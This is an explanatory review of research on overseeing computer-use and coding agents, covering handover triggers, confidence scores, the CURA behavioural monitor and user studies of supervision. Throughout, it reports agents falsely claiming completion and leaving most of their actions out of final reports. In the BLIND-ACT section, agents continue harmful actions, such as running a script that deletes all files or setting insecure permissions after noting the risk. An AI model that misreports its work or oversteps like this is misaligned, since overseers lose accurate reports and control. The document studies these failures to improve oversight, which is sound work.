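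Kumar and colleagues also ran UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker open agent, on the same tasks. It declared failure 142 times, which they interpret as a sign that greater capability made agents less likely to report trouble. But UI-TARS claimed completion in 214 runs and reached the 100-step limit in 147, which together make 361, so nearly all of its declared failures probably came when it had run out of steps and may have had little to do with detecting a problem.

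### Do other agents do the same?

Other agents make false claims at similar rates. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) tested a system that runs several GUI agents in parallel, and the system reported success in 111 of its 125 failures (89%). *VLAA-GUI* (2026) added a completeness check to a desktop agent, but falsely claiming completion was still the agent's most common kind of failure.

Agents that claim completion less often can still be wrong in more than half of their claims. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered web tasks to make them harder. Four of the six text-based agents claimed completion in nearly every altered run, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 claimed completion in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of their claims, respectively, were false. In one task, Gemini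 3.1 Pro submitted a return to Amazon, received a forged confirmation, and finished without checking the order's status.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user complaints about AI agents, counted 679 reports (10.3%) of agents misdescribing what they had done. Newer models may do this less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to falsely claim it has completed a task.

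Handovers may encourage false reports. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) removed a tool that agents needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was no closer to being finished. If the same happens when a person receives the step, the agent may report the job as done before that person has completed it.

Even an accurate report may leave out most of what happened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' final reports mentioned about 9% of the actions they had taken, and that reports were just as incomplete when the work had gone well. For example, an agent could truthfully report that it had booked a ticket without mentioning the month.

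### Confidence scores

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and researchers often use these probabilities to measure its confidence. Kumar and colleagues found that token probabilities predicted the main agent's failures no better than the length of the run did. For UI-TARS, whose token probabilities they could read in full, the best measure separated false completion claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.687. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure is rated riskier than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

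CURA did not test a confidence score trained to judge each step, like the one in OS-Kairos. An agent might give a doubtful click a low score and still claim success at the end, so the 64 false claims do not show that a trigger based on that score would have missed those failures.

A useful confidence score has to rank risky steps below safe ones. This is different from calibration, which means that steps scored at 80% are right 80% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the extreme example of an agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence. The agent is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same for good and bad runs, so any confidence threshold would flag either all of them or none.

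Agents that state their own confidence tend to have the opposite problem. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that their confidence scores were consistently too high but still useful for ranking. A company could compensate by setting a higher threshold, if it had first checked the scores against real outcomes.

The timing of the score matters too. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models do long research tasks on the web and state their confidence after every step. Confidence at the end separated failures from successes well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through the AUROC was no higher than 0.60. Average confidence at that point was 77%, but only 31% of the runs went on to succeed. A threshold of 80% would have flagged 62% of the failing runs, but only 68% of all flags would have been right, barely better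 than flagging runs at random.

Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to agents changing direction, because confidence in a search is a poor predictor of the result if the agent later abandons that search. On command-line tasks, where actions have lasting effects, the midpoint AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models they tested. GUI agents also change files and settings, so their scores may be closer to these, but Li and colleagues did not test desktop control. They tested whether confidence predicts the outcome of the whole task, which is harder than predicting whether the next step is wrong, as a handover trigger must do.

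The best way to estimate an agent's uncertainty about a single click depends on the model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), from the group behind CURA, compared 27 methods on four open models. The methods that worked best for one model on one set of screens usually worked well for that model on others. But rankings of methods from open models barely predicted which would work best on commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (an average correlation of 0.08 across the methods that could be compared). A company that replaces the model inside its agent therefore needs to test its handover trigger again.

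### Watching the agent from outside

CURA itself is a monitor that watches the agent's behaviour. It reads the screenshots, timings and reasoning text that the agent's software already records, and asks the agent nothing. At each step it calculates six signals:

- how often the recent reasoning contained phrases such as "not working" or "different approach"
- how unusual the step was compared with similar steps in successful runs
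- how far the new screen differed from a prediction based on successful runs
- how much text the agent wrote
- how its visits were spread across different screens
- how new the recent screens were

CURA converts each signal to a common scale on which a typical successful step scores about zero. It then adds them up, with signs chosen so that a higher total S_t means more risk. One strange step proves little, so it accumulates the evidence in a running total:

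W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − 0.5).

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 16.97 and each step scores 4.5, W rises by 4 per step and crosses the threshold on the fifth step. If the agent returns to normal after one bad step, W falls by about 0.5 per step until it reaches zero.

To choose the threshold, Kumar and colleagues set a false-alarm budget, such as 10% of successful runs. They started with a very high threshold, which hardly any successful run would cross, and lowered it in stages. At each stage, they ran a statistical test on successful runs they had set aside to check that the false-alarm rate was within the budget. They stopped at the first threshold that failed the test and used the one before it. This procedure keeps false alarms within the budget with 95% confidence, as long as future successful runs resemble the ones used for testing. It does not guarantee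 that the monitor will catch any particular share of failures.

The last two columns here follow from Kumar and colleagues' counts:

| False-alarm budget | Failures caught | Median warning before the end | Alarms that concerned a failure | Runs without an alarm that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.2% | 42 steps | 20 of 27 | 51 of 334 |
| 10% | 42.3% | 31 steps | 30 of 49 | 41 of 312 |
| 20% | 60.6% | 19 steps | 43 of 89 | 28 of 272 |

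With a 10% budget, about three in five alarms were correct, which should give people a reason to take them seriously. But about one in eight runs without an alarm had failed. That is a high rate of failures to miss, and Schuler's figures suggest that most people stop checking when the absence of an alarm is this reliable.

Much of the monitor's success came from detecting that a run was long. With the same 10% budget, an alarm that went off at step 40 caught 34% of failures, while the monitor caught 42.3%. Half of the failed runs lasted 23 steps or fewer, so a 31-step warning was possible only in the longer ones. The monitor caught 61% of failures in tasks that involved several applications, but only two of nine in the browser and none of the five in documents and the media player. The woman's agent would probably have bought the wrong ticket too quickly and smoothly to set off an alarm.

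Such an alarm could still complement a confidence trigger, because it can go off while the agent is confident. But it would make a poor handover request on its own, because Kumar and colleagues could predict from behaviour that a run was failing but could not reliably tell whether a better plan would fix it. A person would learn that something was wrong and have to find out what, much like the crew of Air France 447. The threshold also needs resetting when the agent changes. The false-alarm rate tripled after Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planner.

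### A stronger model answers the alarm

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether intervening after an alarm could turn a failure into a success, but the alarm went to Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, rather than to a person. They reran 70 of the 71 failed tasks with the 20% budget. When the alarm sounded, Opus read the task, the plan, the recent steps and the current screen, then either sent a short correction or ordered a new plan. The alarm sounded in 38 of the 70 runs, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded.

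Adding 23 to the original 290 gives 313 solved tasks, but Kumar and colleagues report 305 for the system with alarms. The difference comes from false alarms. The alarm had also gone off in 46 of the 290 successful runs, and in real use nobody knows in advance which runs will fail. Kumar and colleagues reran those 46 with Opus available, and eight failed, so the total is 290 + 23 − 8 = 305.

Two of those eight failed without any intervention from Opus, so chance contributed. It probably contributed to the 23 rescues too, because a failed task may succeed on a second attempt anyway. Kumar and colleagues did not compare the rescues with reruns without help or with interventions at random moments. Replacing the planner with Opus on all the failed tasks also rescued 23, though not the same 23.

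Opus received the recent history every time and did not have to write its own report. A person coming from other work might understand the user's wishes better but know less about the run, so the number of rescues is weak evidence of how many failures a human overseer would fix.

### Agents that see a problem and continue

Agents sometimes fail because they don't question a task when they should. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines et al., 2026) introduces BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 tasks with harmful contexts, missing details or contradictory goals. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name and ran it without reading it, which deleted all the files.

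Across nine models, most of them from 2025, the agents showed an intention to continue regardless in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried it out in 41.3%. On the tasks with missing details, where asking the user would often have helped, the figures were 74.0% and 42.6%. Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks through trial runs until the tasks reliably provoked this behaviour, so these are not the rates to expect in ordinary use. Another model judged the runs and agreed with human judges on about 94% of the ratings in a sample.

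Telling agents to pause and reflect before each step reduced the average from 80.8% to 61.4%. For Claude Opus 4, the figure fell from 63.3% to 21.1%. But some agents recognised a danger and went ahead anyway. One user asked for some confidential files to be protected by giving everyone full access to them. OpenAI's o4-mini noted that this was insecure, suggested a safer setting, and then typed the insecure command.

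A confidence trigger might not have stopped the command. If the score estimates whether a step carries out the user's instruction, a high score would have been correct, because the user had asked for exactly that setting. To catch the contradiction, the agent would have to score whether the instruction serves the user's purpose.

### Confidence in the wrong goal

Kumar and colleagues describe a document-editing task in which the planner made mistaken assumptions about the style the document needed, and the executor carried out the plan correctly. The result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. Given the right content, the same executor scored 0.99 in 32 steps. The monitor could not tell the two runs apart, because the agent behaved normally in both.

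The agent can score a step only against its own understanding of the goal. If g is what the user wants and b is what the agent believes the user wants, the score estimates

P(the step is right | the goal is b),

whereas the user needs to know

P(the step is right | the goal is g).

The two can differ completely. The woman's agent chose a morning train to Leeds. Suppose she wanted an evening one but didn't say so, and the agent assumed she would travel in the morning. It could find the right page, read the timetable correctly and click where it meant to, with high confidence at every step. With a stricter confidence threshold, the agent would ask her more questions about other steps before it asked about this one.

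Better training could help if it lowered the agent's confidence in the assumption. An agent that has often seen people correct its choice of departure time might learn to give that choice a low score and ask the user. But a confidence trigger will still miss any mistaken belief in which the agent's confidence remains high, even if the agent scores its clicks accurately.

To catch these errors, the person has to see the agent's assumptions, even when the agent is confident. A payment rule would give the woman a chance to notice the departure time before her card is charged. The agent could also list its assumptions before it starts, and she could change "morning" to "evening" in a few seconds. Kumar and colleagues suggest a check that separates the parts of the agent's plan that rest on evidence from those that rest only on belief. This check could flag the morning train, since nothing in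 her instruction supports it.

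## Experiments with people overseeing computer-use agents

A user who corrects an agent's wrong assumptions before it starts does not have to catch them while it works. Experiments with real users give some support to this early correction. They also show that people often miss an agent's mistakes, even when they watch it work or check the finished result.

### Preventing mistakes and correcting them

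*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of overseeing an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. Chen and colleagues measured how often the agent took a problematic action and how often participants successfully intervened once such an action was visible.

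The choice of oversight strategy affected how often agents took problematic actions more reliably than it affected how well people stopped them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies did not become correspondingly better at stopping those that remained.

A simple formula shows why the difference matters. If q is the share of tasks in which the agent makes a mistake and k is the share of those mistakes that the person corrects, the share of tasks left with a mistake is

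U = q(1 − k).

Suppose q is 0.4 and k is 0.5, so that 20% of tasks end badly. A plan that halves q reduces this to 10%, even if the user is still as likely to miss a mistake when the agent makes one. However, a plan cannot cover what the agent only finds out on the page. For example, the woman would have approved a plan to choose 19 March, but the calendar would still have opened on April.

The evidence that k barely changed is weaker than the evidence that q fell. People can only correct mistakes that occur, so a strategy that prevents mistakes leaves fewer chances to measure how well people correct them. With 48 people and four strategies, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement in k.

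The study's qualitative findings suggest that one reason people did not intervene was that they did not recognise when their judgement was needed, even though they had the means to stop the agent. The drivers on the test track had the same difficulty when they saw the object ahead but expected the car to steer around it. Successful intervention is only an indirect measure of situation awareness, because someone may stop an agent out of general caution, or understand exactly what it is doing and still wait too long.

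### Requests triggered by risk

OpenAI's agent Operator asks for approval before it places an order or sends an email, a rule much like the one planned for Copilot Studio. The user can do other work until a request arrives, much as with a confidence trigger, but the two triggers stop the agent at different steps.

If p is the probability that a step is right and C is the cost of getting it wrong, the expected cost of letting the agent continue is

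(1 − p) × C.

A confidence trigger depends only on the agent's confidence, p, and a risk trigger only on the harm an error would do, C. If an agent is 99% sure of a payment, a confidence trigger set at 95% would let the payment through, but a risk trigger would still stop it. If the agent is 50% sure which way to scroll, the confidence trigger would make it ask the human, although a wrong scroll would do almost no harm.

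As an agent improves, it makes fewer confidence-based requests, while risk-based requests continue as long as it makes payments and give the person regular occasions to check its work. But if the agent gets 99% of its payments right, only one payment request in 100 concerns an error, and the alarm experiments suggest that people will learn to approve such requests without much thought.

Deciding which actions are risky is difficult. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had reviewers judge 125 agent actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A designer can at least compare a confidence score with whether the step was right, though users sometimes disagree about that too.

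### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* tested whether supervision protects people from dark patterns, which are interface designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to sharing personal data. Twenty-two participants each did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on another eight. The tasks took place on imitation shopping, social media and video sites, with one dark pattern per site. The experimenters did not tell participants that the study was about dark patterns.

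In the supervision condition, participants watched a recording of Operator at work. They could pause it, let it play on to show approval, or skip the rest to show disagreement. The paper reports that participants were less likely to fall for dark patterns when supervising in 14 of the 16 tasks. But its figures show improvement in ten tasks, no change in four where everyone already avoided the dark pattern, and a decline in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so a fall from 100% to 91% represents one person.

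It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the people. When the researchers ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns by itself. People supervising it avoided those same 11 between 91% and 100% of the time, which may largely reflect Operator's own choices. On the other five tasks, Operator had stopped to ask for confirmation. These are the shares of people who avoided the dark pattern in those five:

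| Dark pattern | Working alone | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Relevant information disguised | 20% | 33% |

Supervision seems to have helped against four of the five dark patterns, and the gain on preselected settings was large. This is evidence that a person watching an agent can do better than a person working alone. But people still fell for three of the five patterns at least half the time. If the recordings resembled the earlier runs, the agent had asked for help with these decisions, so a well-timed request did not ensure a good answer.

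People avoided many dark patterns without recognising them, often because they ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. That caution was useful, but participants lost nothing by skipping a recording, and someone who needs the purchase might let the agent continue. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) accounts for this by measuring both the share of unauthorised actions that people block and the share of necessary actions that still go ahead, so a person who blocked everything would score perfectly on the first measure but zero on the second.

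Supervision also seems to have narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had chosen and missed manipulative claims about other products. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Eight said they switched between reading the agent's written plan and watching its actions on the screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

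After each task, participants also reported whether they had noticed anything manipulative. They answered no 66% of the time when supervising the agent and 59% when working alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The question measured one part of situation awareness, but not whether people knew what the agent had done or would do next. The study also could not show what happens when problems are rare, because every site contained a dark pattern and each session lasted about an hour.

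### The aquarium tickets

People supervising a recording have little else to do. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary use by having 12 people run three tasks at once. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that asks for approval before doing anything irreversible. Users can edit its plan before it starts and take over the browser at any time.

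In one task, participants asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. The family had two adults and children aged five and two. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common problem, which happened six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

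The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right time. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them, so neither the requested correction nor the unprompted one succeeded. Noticing a mistake is of limited use if the agent cannot correct it and the person does not do the work by hand.

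A trigger that scores each action might have missed the residency assumption. The aquarium's website required visitors to tick a box to claim residency, and the agent left it blank, so there was no click to score. On the Seattle Children's Museum's website, which showed all its prices on one page, the same agent consistently assumed that the user was a resident. Its assumption apparently depended on the website's layout, so a user could not have learned a simple rule for predicting it.

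Omissions also caused trouble in another task, in which participants asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe website. Five of ten attempts failed, mostly because the agent did not scroll down to the appetizer section. The third task, adding a pizza to a shopping cart, went wrong in only one of nine attempts. In that attempt, the participant read and believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two.

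Participants sometimes disagreed about what counted as a mistake. Aquarium prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices. In the recipe task, one of these three received five of the six relevant recipes, noticed that one was missing and considered the result good enough. A confidence score can't be accurate for all these users unless it accounts for which answer each of them wants.

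The failure rates are only rough because the study had 12 participants, all employees of one large technology company. It also did not measure situation awareness directly. The agent it tested failed often, with ten wrong answers in 12 attempts on one task. These frequent failures should have given people a reason to check, which makes the missed assumptions more worrying.

### Coming back to an agent's work

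Eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and review its work later. They would then depend on the trace, a record of the agent's plans, actions, explanations and screenshots. They valued having screenshots to return to, but most found the trace too long and repetitive. One said it was hard to go back if she did not check immediately or missed the point.

Some participants noticed a warning sign but did not pursue it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust the result anyway. Others returned because the agent needed approval for an action. They wanted to propose something else but could only accept or reject its suggestion.

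Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested three shorter ways of presenting a trace. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They could still open the full trace. The designs were:

- a flowchart of the agent's actions
- a written explanation with links to screenshots
- a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked to evidence

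People identified 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written explanation and 65% with the list. But each design was used with a different set of tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. People also took longest with the list.

The flowchart's poor result fits with what people wrote about their mistakes. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A summary can make this worse by showing a sensible sequence of steps and leaving out the one that went wrong. In a flowchart of the train booking, the boxes for opening the rail company's site, choosing a date, selecting a train and paying would all look right.

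In the last study, another 12 people compared the usual Magentic-UI trace with an improved version. The new display listed requirements and assumptions and linked each one to highlighted evidence in the trace. Each participant judged four answers with each display, two right and two wrong, with about five minutes for each. The counts in this table follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report:

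| Outcome | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people identified | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers that people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when they identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People did not find more wrong answers with the new display. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because they stopped rejecting two correct answers. They found errors faster with the new display, but were also more confident when they missed one.

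Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as Hedges' g, which measures a difference in units of standard deviation and corrects for small samples. The effect on accuracy was 0.18 (95% interval −0.52 to 0.94), so the display could have made people somewhat less accurate or considerably more accurate. The effect on time for errors that people found was −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12), which is also compatible with no improvement. The effect on people's confidence when they missed errors was 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88). That interval barely excludes zero and is based on 11 missed errors with each display, but the increase in false confidence is concerning enough that a larger experiment should test it.

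A plausible reason is that the display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met. The researchers made the lists by hand, but they followed the agent's account even where it was wrong. In the train booking, a similar list would have put a green tick beside "19 March" if the agent had recorded that date as chosen. A list of assumptions can show what the agent has identified as an assumption, such as a morning departure, but not errors it has recorded as facts. Participants liked the assumptions and some used them to find errors, so they may still be worth showing, preferably without a tick that looks like independent confirmation.

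The participants knew that their job was to judge the answers, and they could use a browser without restriction. Half of the answers were wrong, and many participants redid the task themselves. They still missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Someone who returns from other work and glances at a finished run will probably miss a larger share of silent errors, although they may know their own task better than these participants did.

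The experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested only part of what happens when a person returns to a task given to an agent. Participants were asked to imagine that they had assigned the task and come back to it, so they did not have to interrupt other work or remember their original instruction. The agent had also stopped permanently, whereas a person answering a handover request has to work out what has happened and then decide what should happen next.

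### When people step in without being asked

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) collected 400 web sessions from 20 people using CowPilot. Each person did ten standard tasks, such as searching for a used car, and ten of their own choosing. CowPilot highlighted each action it proposed and let the user decide whether to step in.

On the standard tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps per session and the person took 1.6. On the tasks people chose, the figures were 6.1 and 0.9. (Guo and colleagues also give a total of 1,476 human actions, which would mean about 3.7 per session, so the exact amount of intervention is uncertain.)

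People intervened for three reasons. They corrected mistakes, such as when the agent chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product, or repeated the same useless action. They took over on parts of a website that the agent handled badly, such as drop-down menus and tests meant to keep out bots. They also stepped in when they realized they had a preference they had not mentioned. Someone might ask the agent to buy toothpaste and think about the brand only when they saw it choosing one.

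That last reason is a problem for any arrangement where the person looks only when asked. By watching, people found out what they wanted as well as whether the agent was getting it right. The agent cannot easily ask about a preference it has no reason to suspect, and the user may not think of it until they see the agent make a choice. A user who returns only when the job is done may find that the agent has bought the wrong toothpaste without making any mistake it could have recognised.

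Guo and colleagues grouped participants by how often, how much and how late they intervened, and by whether they gave control back:

- Hands-off users let the agent finish nearly everything.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and alternated with the agent.
- Collaborative users made short interventions, generally earlier in the task, and then let the agent continue.
- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and usually finished the task themselves.

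An agent that relies on people to notice silent errors will get little help from hands-off users. Takeover users can rescue a task, but they tend to begin when the agent has already taken most of the steps. However, the four groups average five people each, and the method used to form them always produces the number of groups the researcher chooses. The groups are useful descriptions, but the study cannot show how common each style is or whether a person keeps the same style for months.

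It also cannot show how many errors people missed. Someone who never intervened might have been inattentive or might have watched carefully and seen nothing worth changing. Participants could try a task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit, so the collection may leave out some of the worst runs. Guo and colleagues did not measure situation awareness or what happens when errors are rare. Most participants spent 60 to 90 minutes on the whole set of tasks.

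### An agent that predicts when its user would step in

Guo and colleagues used these sessions to build another kind of trigger, training models to predict at each step whether the person was about to intervene. The trigger is therefore based on predictions of the user's behaviour and does not directly estimate whether the agent's step is right.

The best model's predictions of whether people would intervene were correct on 85.3% of test steps. A rule that never predicts an intervention would be equally accurate, because people intervened on only about one step in seven. The reported improvement of more than 60 percentage points is relative to untrained models that did far worse than this rule. Based on the published rates, the best model identified eight of the 37 steps on which people intervened and gave eight false alarms. A smaller model also identified eight.

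Even so, people liked PlowPilot, an agent built on the smaller model. It asked for help only when the model predicted that the user would want to intervene. Sixteen people rated it on average 36.8% higher than the original participants had rated CowPilot. When asked whether they finished faster than they would have without the agent, they gave it 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.05 for CowPilot. Only four of the 16 had used both, and Guo and colleagues did not assign people to the two agents at random, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

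Guo and colleagues report that users were more satisfied because they no longer needed to monitor the agent continuously. But if people stop watching between requests, many useful corrections could be lost. If a trigger identifies eight of 37 moments when a watchful person would have stepped in, nobody steps in at the other 29. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary. To find out, the experimenters would have needed to count the mistakes left in the finished tasks, but they report ratings instead.

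### Beyond the first hour

People might learn from such mistakes and become better overseers. Several participants in the first Magentic-UI study expected to learn, with more time, what the agent could do and where to check it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues instead that extended use of AI weakens the skills and attention that oversight requires, and that repeated approval requests produce "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

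They argue from earlier research and report no new experiment. Much of their evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and from developers' accounts of working with coding agents. Both expectations could be right. A user might become very good at spotting one agent's habitual mistakes with drop-down menus but less likely to look for a mistake they have never seen.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue, and keep them in practice at the underlying work. They also want developers to add pauses at important points and help people regain situation awareness when they return to a task. These measures resemble the periods of manual control that worked in the adaptive automation experiments, but researchers still need to test how often overseers of GUI agents need them.

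They also warn that poor oversight could reinforce itself if developers train the agent on people's responses. Suppose the woman approves a payment without noticing that the ticket is for April, and the developer records her approval as evidence that the agent chose correctly. An agent trained on enough approvals like hers could become more confident in the same mistake, and a confidence trigger would then be less likely to fire.

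## Coding agents: silent defects in the laboratory and habits in the field

Careless approvals like hers leave little trace on a booking site, but coding agents usually keep a log of every request and reply. Programmers were also the first to use agents on a large scale, so there is more evidence about their habits than about anyone else's. A coding agent writes and edits program files, runs commands and tests the result. It is not a GUI agent, because it works mainly with text instead of clicking through a graphical interface. Its users can check its work by running the finished program or by reading a diff, which compares the old and new files line by line. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that software is unusually easy to supervise for such reasons. However, checking code takes programming skill, which reading a date on a ticket does not.

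### Defects that pass the checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. For each task, participants asked an agent to write one Python function that met a written brief, and the agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could then read the code, edit it, try it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. Before moving on, they had to run automatic checks, whose contents they could not see, and the code had to pass. The experimenters told them beforehand that these checks covered only basic functionality.

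Each participant received two tasks of each kind:

- correct code, which passed the checks
- code with a silent defect, which was wrong but still passed
- code with a visible failure, which failed the checks and came with a comment exposing the problem

In one task, the function had to add up customers' charges and subtract their refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge of 50 and a refund of 50 would have seen a balance of 50 instead of zero. In another task, the function had to merge class times that overlapped, but the agent's code also merged classes that ran back to back, because one comparison used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than".

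Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues report that people readily identified the visible failures but give no separate count. A count would be hard to interpret, because nobody could leave a task while the checks were failing. The visible failure was like an ideal handover request because it was always justified, came with an explanation of the problem and could not be ignored. A message with no information beyond the agent's uncertainty would presumably help less.

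People who missed a silent defect seldom suspected it. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly lower after a miss than after a fix, at 4.12 compared with 4.30 in the first half of the experiment and 3.94 compared with 4.22 in the second. A company therefore could not use reviewers' confidence ratings to find the errors they had missed.

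Time was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference must be the time it takes to fix something. They also went without typing for 62% of the time when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it, probably because they were reading and thinking. Software that measured attention by counting keystrokes would have rated them as less engaged on the tasks where they fixed the defect. Eye tracking and heart measurements did not reliably separate the two groups of tasks.

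Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits Bainbridge's concern about skills that fade with disuse, because knowing how to do the work themselves seems to have helped people oversee it.

### Checking without finding anything

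Most participants did not simply accept the code. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, they did some checking beyond the compulsory checks. The 43 misses break down as follows:

- In 6, the participant relied on the compulsory checks alone.
- In 23, the participant checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 5, the participant tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered.
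- In 5, the participant produced output that exposed the defect and did not recognise it.
- In 4, the participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

In two-thirds of the misses, people never tested for a specific error. The woman with the train ticket could fail in the same way if she opened the booking page, saw a ticket to Leeds on the 19th and closed it. To catch the error, she would have to consider that the agent might have got the month wrong.

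The 39% here is not much higher than the 30% assumed, in the table of silent errors in the section on alarms, for a person who still checks between requests. It may even be inflated, because these participants had no other work to do and four of their six tasks began with a defect, far more than a good agent would produce. But low stakes may have reduced it. One participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort, and people may take more care over their own money or their employer's code.

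Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in their first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. They were no more likely to do extra checking in the later tasks, but more of them tested a requirement that mattered and understood the result. Several said that learning about a failure had made them more suspicious. Everyone received this feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement. If the feedback did help, it would be an easier remedy than the ten-minute return to manual control that worked in the gauge experiments. But users of a real agent get such feedback only when a silent error is discovered.

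### After a visible failure

The experiment also roughly tests whether a handover request helps people notice errors that the agent does not flag. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more careful and that a single success undid this effect.

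They call this suggestive, and there are good reasons for caution. Only six people contributed to the 1 of 11, nearly all of them with two tasks each, so a few weak programmers could account for it. The defects also differed in difficulty. Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 attempts and the defect with back-to-back classes in 1 of 12, and the two sequences contained different mixtures of tasks. The difference remained statistically significant when adjusted for each task's average, but only two of the six tasks appeared in both sequences.

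The 9% figure is also lower than the explanation predicts. People who met silent defects before the visible failure fixed 39% of them. If the failure briefly raised their attention and the effect then wore off, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%. Chance, the choice of tasks or the particular six people probably contributed to the low figure. Over all the sequences, participants did about equally well before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%).

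If the effect is real but short-lived, its value depends on how often the agent asks. A request every few steps might keep a person alert, but a weekly request would protect only the steps just after it.

### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

The experiment lasted six tasks, whereas many programmers use an agent every day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can stop to ask its user a question, and the user can interrupt it at any time. Anthropic compared how often each happened in about 500,000 sessions and found that, on complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, while people interrupted only slightly more often.

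Anthropic considers these stops an important kind of oversight. During training, it puts Claude in ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of making assumptions, and it encourages other developers to do the same. Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

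Many of the stops have little to do with doubt about a particular step. When Claude classified a large sample of them, the most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Other reasons were to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), obtain a password or other access (12%), and get approval (11%). The figures exclude errors Claude made without stopping, so they cannot be used to calculate its trigger recall.

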